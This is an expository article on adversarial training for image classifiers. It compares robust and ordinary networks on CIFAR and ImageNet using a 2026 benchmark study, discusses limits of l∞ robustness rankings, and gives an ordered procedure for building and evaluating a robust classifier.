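Papers on adversarial training usually compare a network's clean accuracy with that of other robust networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The third column below includes only networks for which an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture had a published accuracy. The last column uses the leader under the best known attack:

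| Test | Mean gap to the best ordinary network | Mean gap to the same architecture | Leader's gap to the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 12.01 | 7.92 | 5.82 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 7.71 | 4.04 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 29.47 | 13.96 | 20.86 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 17.88 | 8.52 | 12.38 |

Bunzel reports a gap of 4.0 to 21.0 points for the leaders, but ranked the networks by their AutoAttack results, which puts the MeanSparse networks first. Ranking by the best known attack instead barely changes the range, to 4.0 to 20.9 points. Two figure captions in *VanillaBench* wrongly give 64%, one as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network and the other as the highest robust accuracy. Both contradict the study's tables and the leaderboard.

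The gap to the best ordinary network overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network in the comparison is CoCa, which learned from billions of images, yet it is the reference even in the category meant to exclude extra data. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, though that comparison includes many older robust networks. It also uses approximate matches for the largest networks, so the table omits them.

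With plenty of generated data, the drop in clean accuracy can be much smaller. Croce and colleagues list an ordinary WRN-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.34 points above the robust one trained by Wang, Pang and colleagues. If the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image, the robust network classifies more images correctly overall once an attacker alters about 3.4% of them. For CIFAR-100, using Bunzel's figure of 80.75% for the ordinary network, the threshold is about 17%. The ordinary networks were trained without generated images, so both comparisons may understate the drop in clean accuracy.

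Combining a robust network with an ordinary one after training can also recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS does this and reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is 7.86 points higher than the leader's and its robust accuracy is 0.86 points lower, but it has to run two networks for every image.

### What a ranking under the l∞ norm leaves out

The ranking of methods can change with the norm. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, TRADES no longer beat standard adversarial training. It scored 65.93% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.36% for standard adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 3.8 points lower. RAAT was still ahead of both, at 67.95%.

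Robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks with l∞ adversarial training classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of corruption, but a user who expects fog should test on fog. A high score against l∞ attacks is also no evidence of resistance to attacks that nobody considered during training, such as a sticker on an object.

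An average can also hide a weak class. A robust accuracy of 70% over ten equally common classes could mean 75% for nine of them and 25% for the tenth. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the sampling error for one class is about one and a half points, much smaller than such a gap. Anyone comparing two methods for a task with one critical class, such as stop signs, should compare their robust accuracy on that class separately.

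Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a network is more uncertain about the images it misclassifies. Sournac and colleagues let networks abstain when their uncertainty was high. With AugMix augmentation and a 5% risk of error, TRADES with AWP could classify only 26% of attacked images, and improved KL 23%. Averaged over four kinds of augmentation, improved KL was more accurate than standard training but slightly worse at assigning high uncertainty to its mistakes.

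### An order for making the choices

The evidence suggests the following order for someone building a robust classifier:

1. Write down the threat model: the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows, and any other changes the classifier must withstand. Estimate how often attacks will occur, because this determines how much clean accuracy is worth giving up.
2. Train a plain PGD baseline at least three times, and use a separate validation set to choose the checkpoint. For CIFAR-10, a minibatch of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and ten attack steps of 2/255 are a reasonable start. At 8/255, AutoAttack should leave about 47% to 48% on a ResNet-18 and 51% to 52% on a WRN-34-10. If the figure is much lower, fix the settings before trying anything new.
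3. Add data, preferably from a good generator, and lengthen training to make use of it.
4. Add weight averaging. If robust accuracy still falls late in training, try AWP as well.
5. Replace the loss, starting with TRADES and a few values of β.
6. Test each step with AutoAttack on validation images, and keep the change only if its gain exceeds the spread between runs. Use the test images once, for the finished network.

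Strong evidence supports starting with the baseline, since poor settings can lower performance by seven points. The evidence for adding data next is also strong, because data brings the largest gains and changes how much the other methods help. AWP and CutMix, for example, helped little or not at all once training included many extra images, so anyone who tunes them first may have to retune them. If a dataset has no good generator and no more images can be collected, AWP moves up to third place.

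Putting weight averaging before AWP is a judgement based on compute, since averaging adds almost none. On the hardware that Sournac and colleagues used, 200 epochs of TRADES with AWP take about 30 hours, so three runs take almost four days.

The evidence for changing the loss last is weaker. Improved KL added only about 0.4 points to a network trained with generated images, but that gain was measured against another advanced loss. The leading networks already use TRADES, so their rankings don't show how they would have done with ordinary cross-entropy. A team with enough computation should try both losses after adding the data.

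Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a gain clear, but it can miss methods that work only together. CutMix improved robustness only with weight averaging, and EV-AT looked worse than standard training until AWP was added. The practitioner should therefore build the full combination, then remove each part in turn and retrain. A part whose removal makes no measurable difference can stay out, which saves computation and leaves fewer settings to tune. If the final network contains anything that blocks or distorts gradients, or shows any of the usual signs of gradient masking, it should also be tested with an attack designed for it, because MeanSparse would have passed an evaluation that used only AutoAttack.
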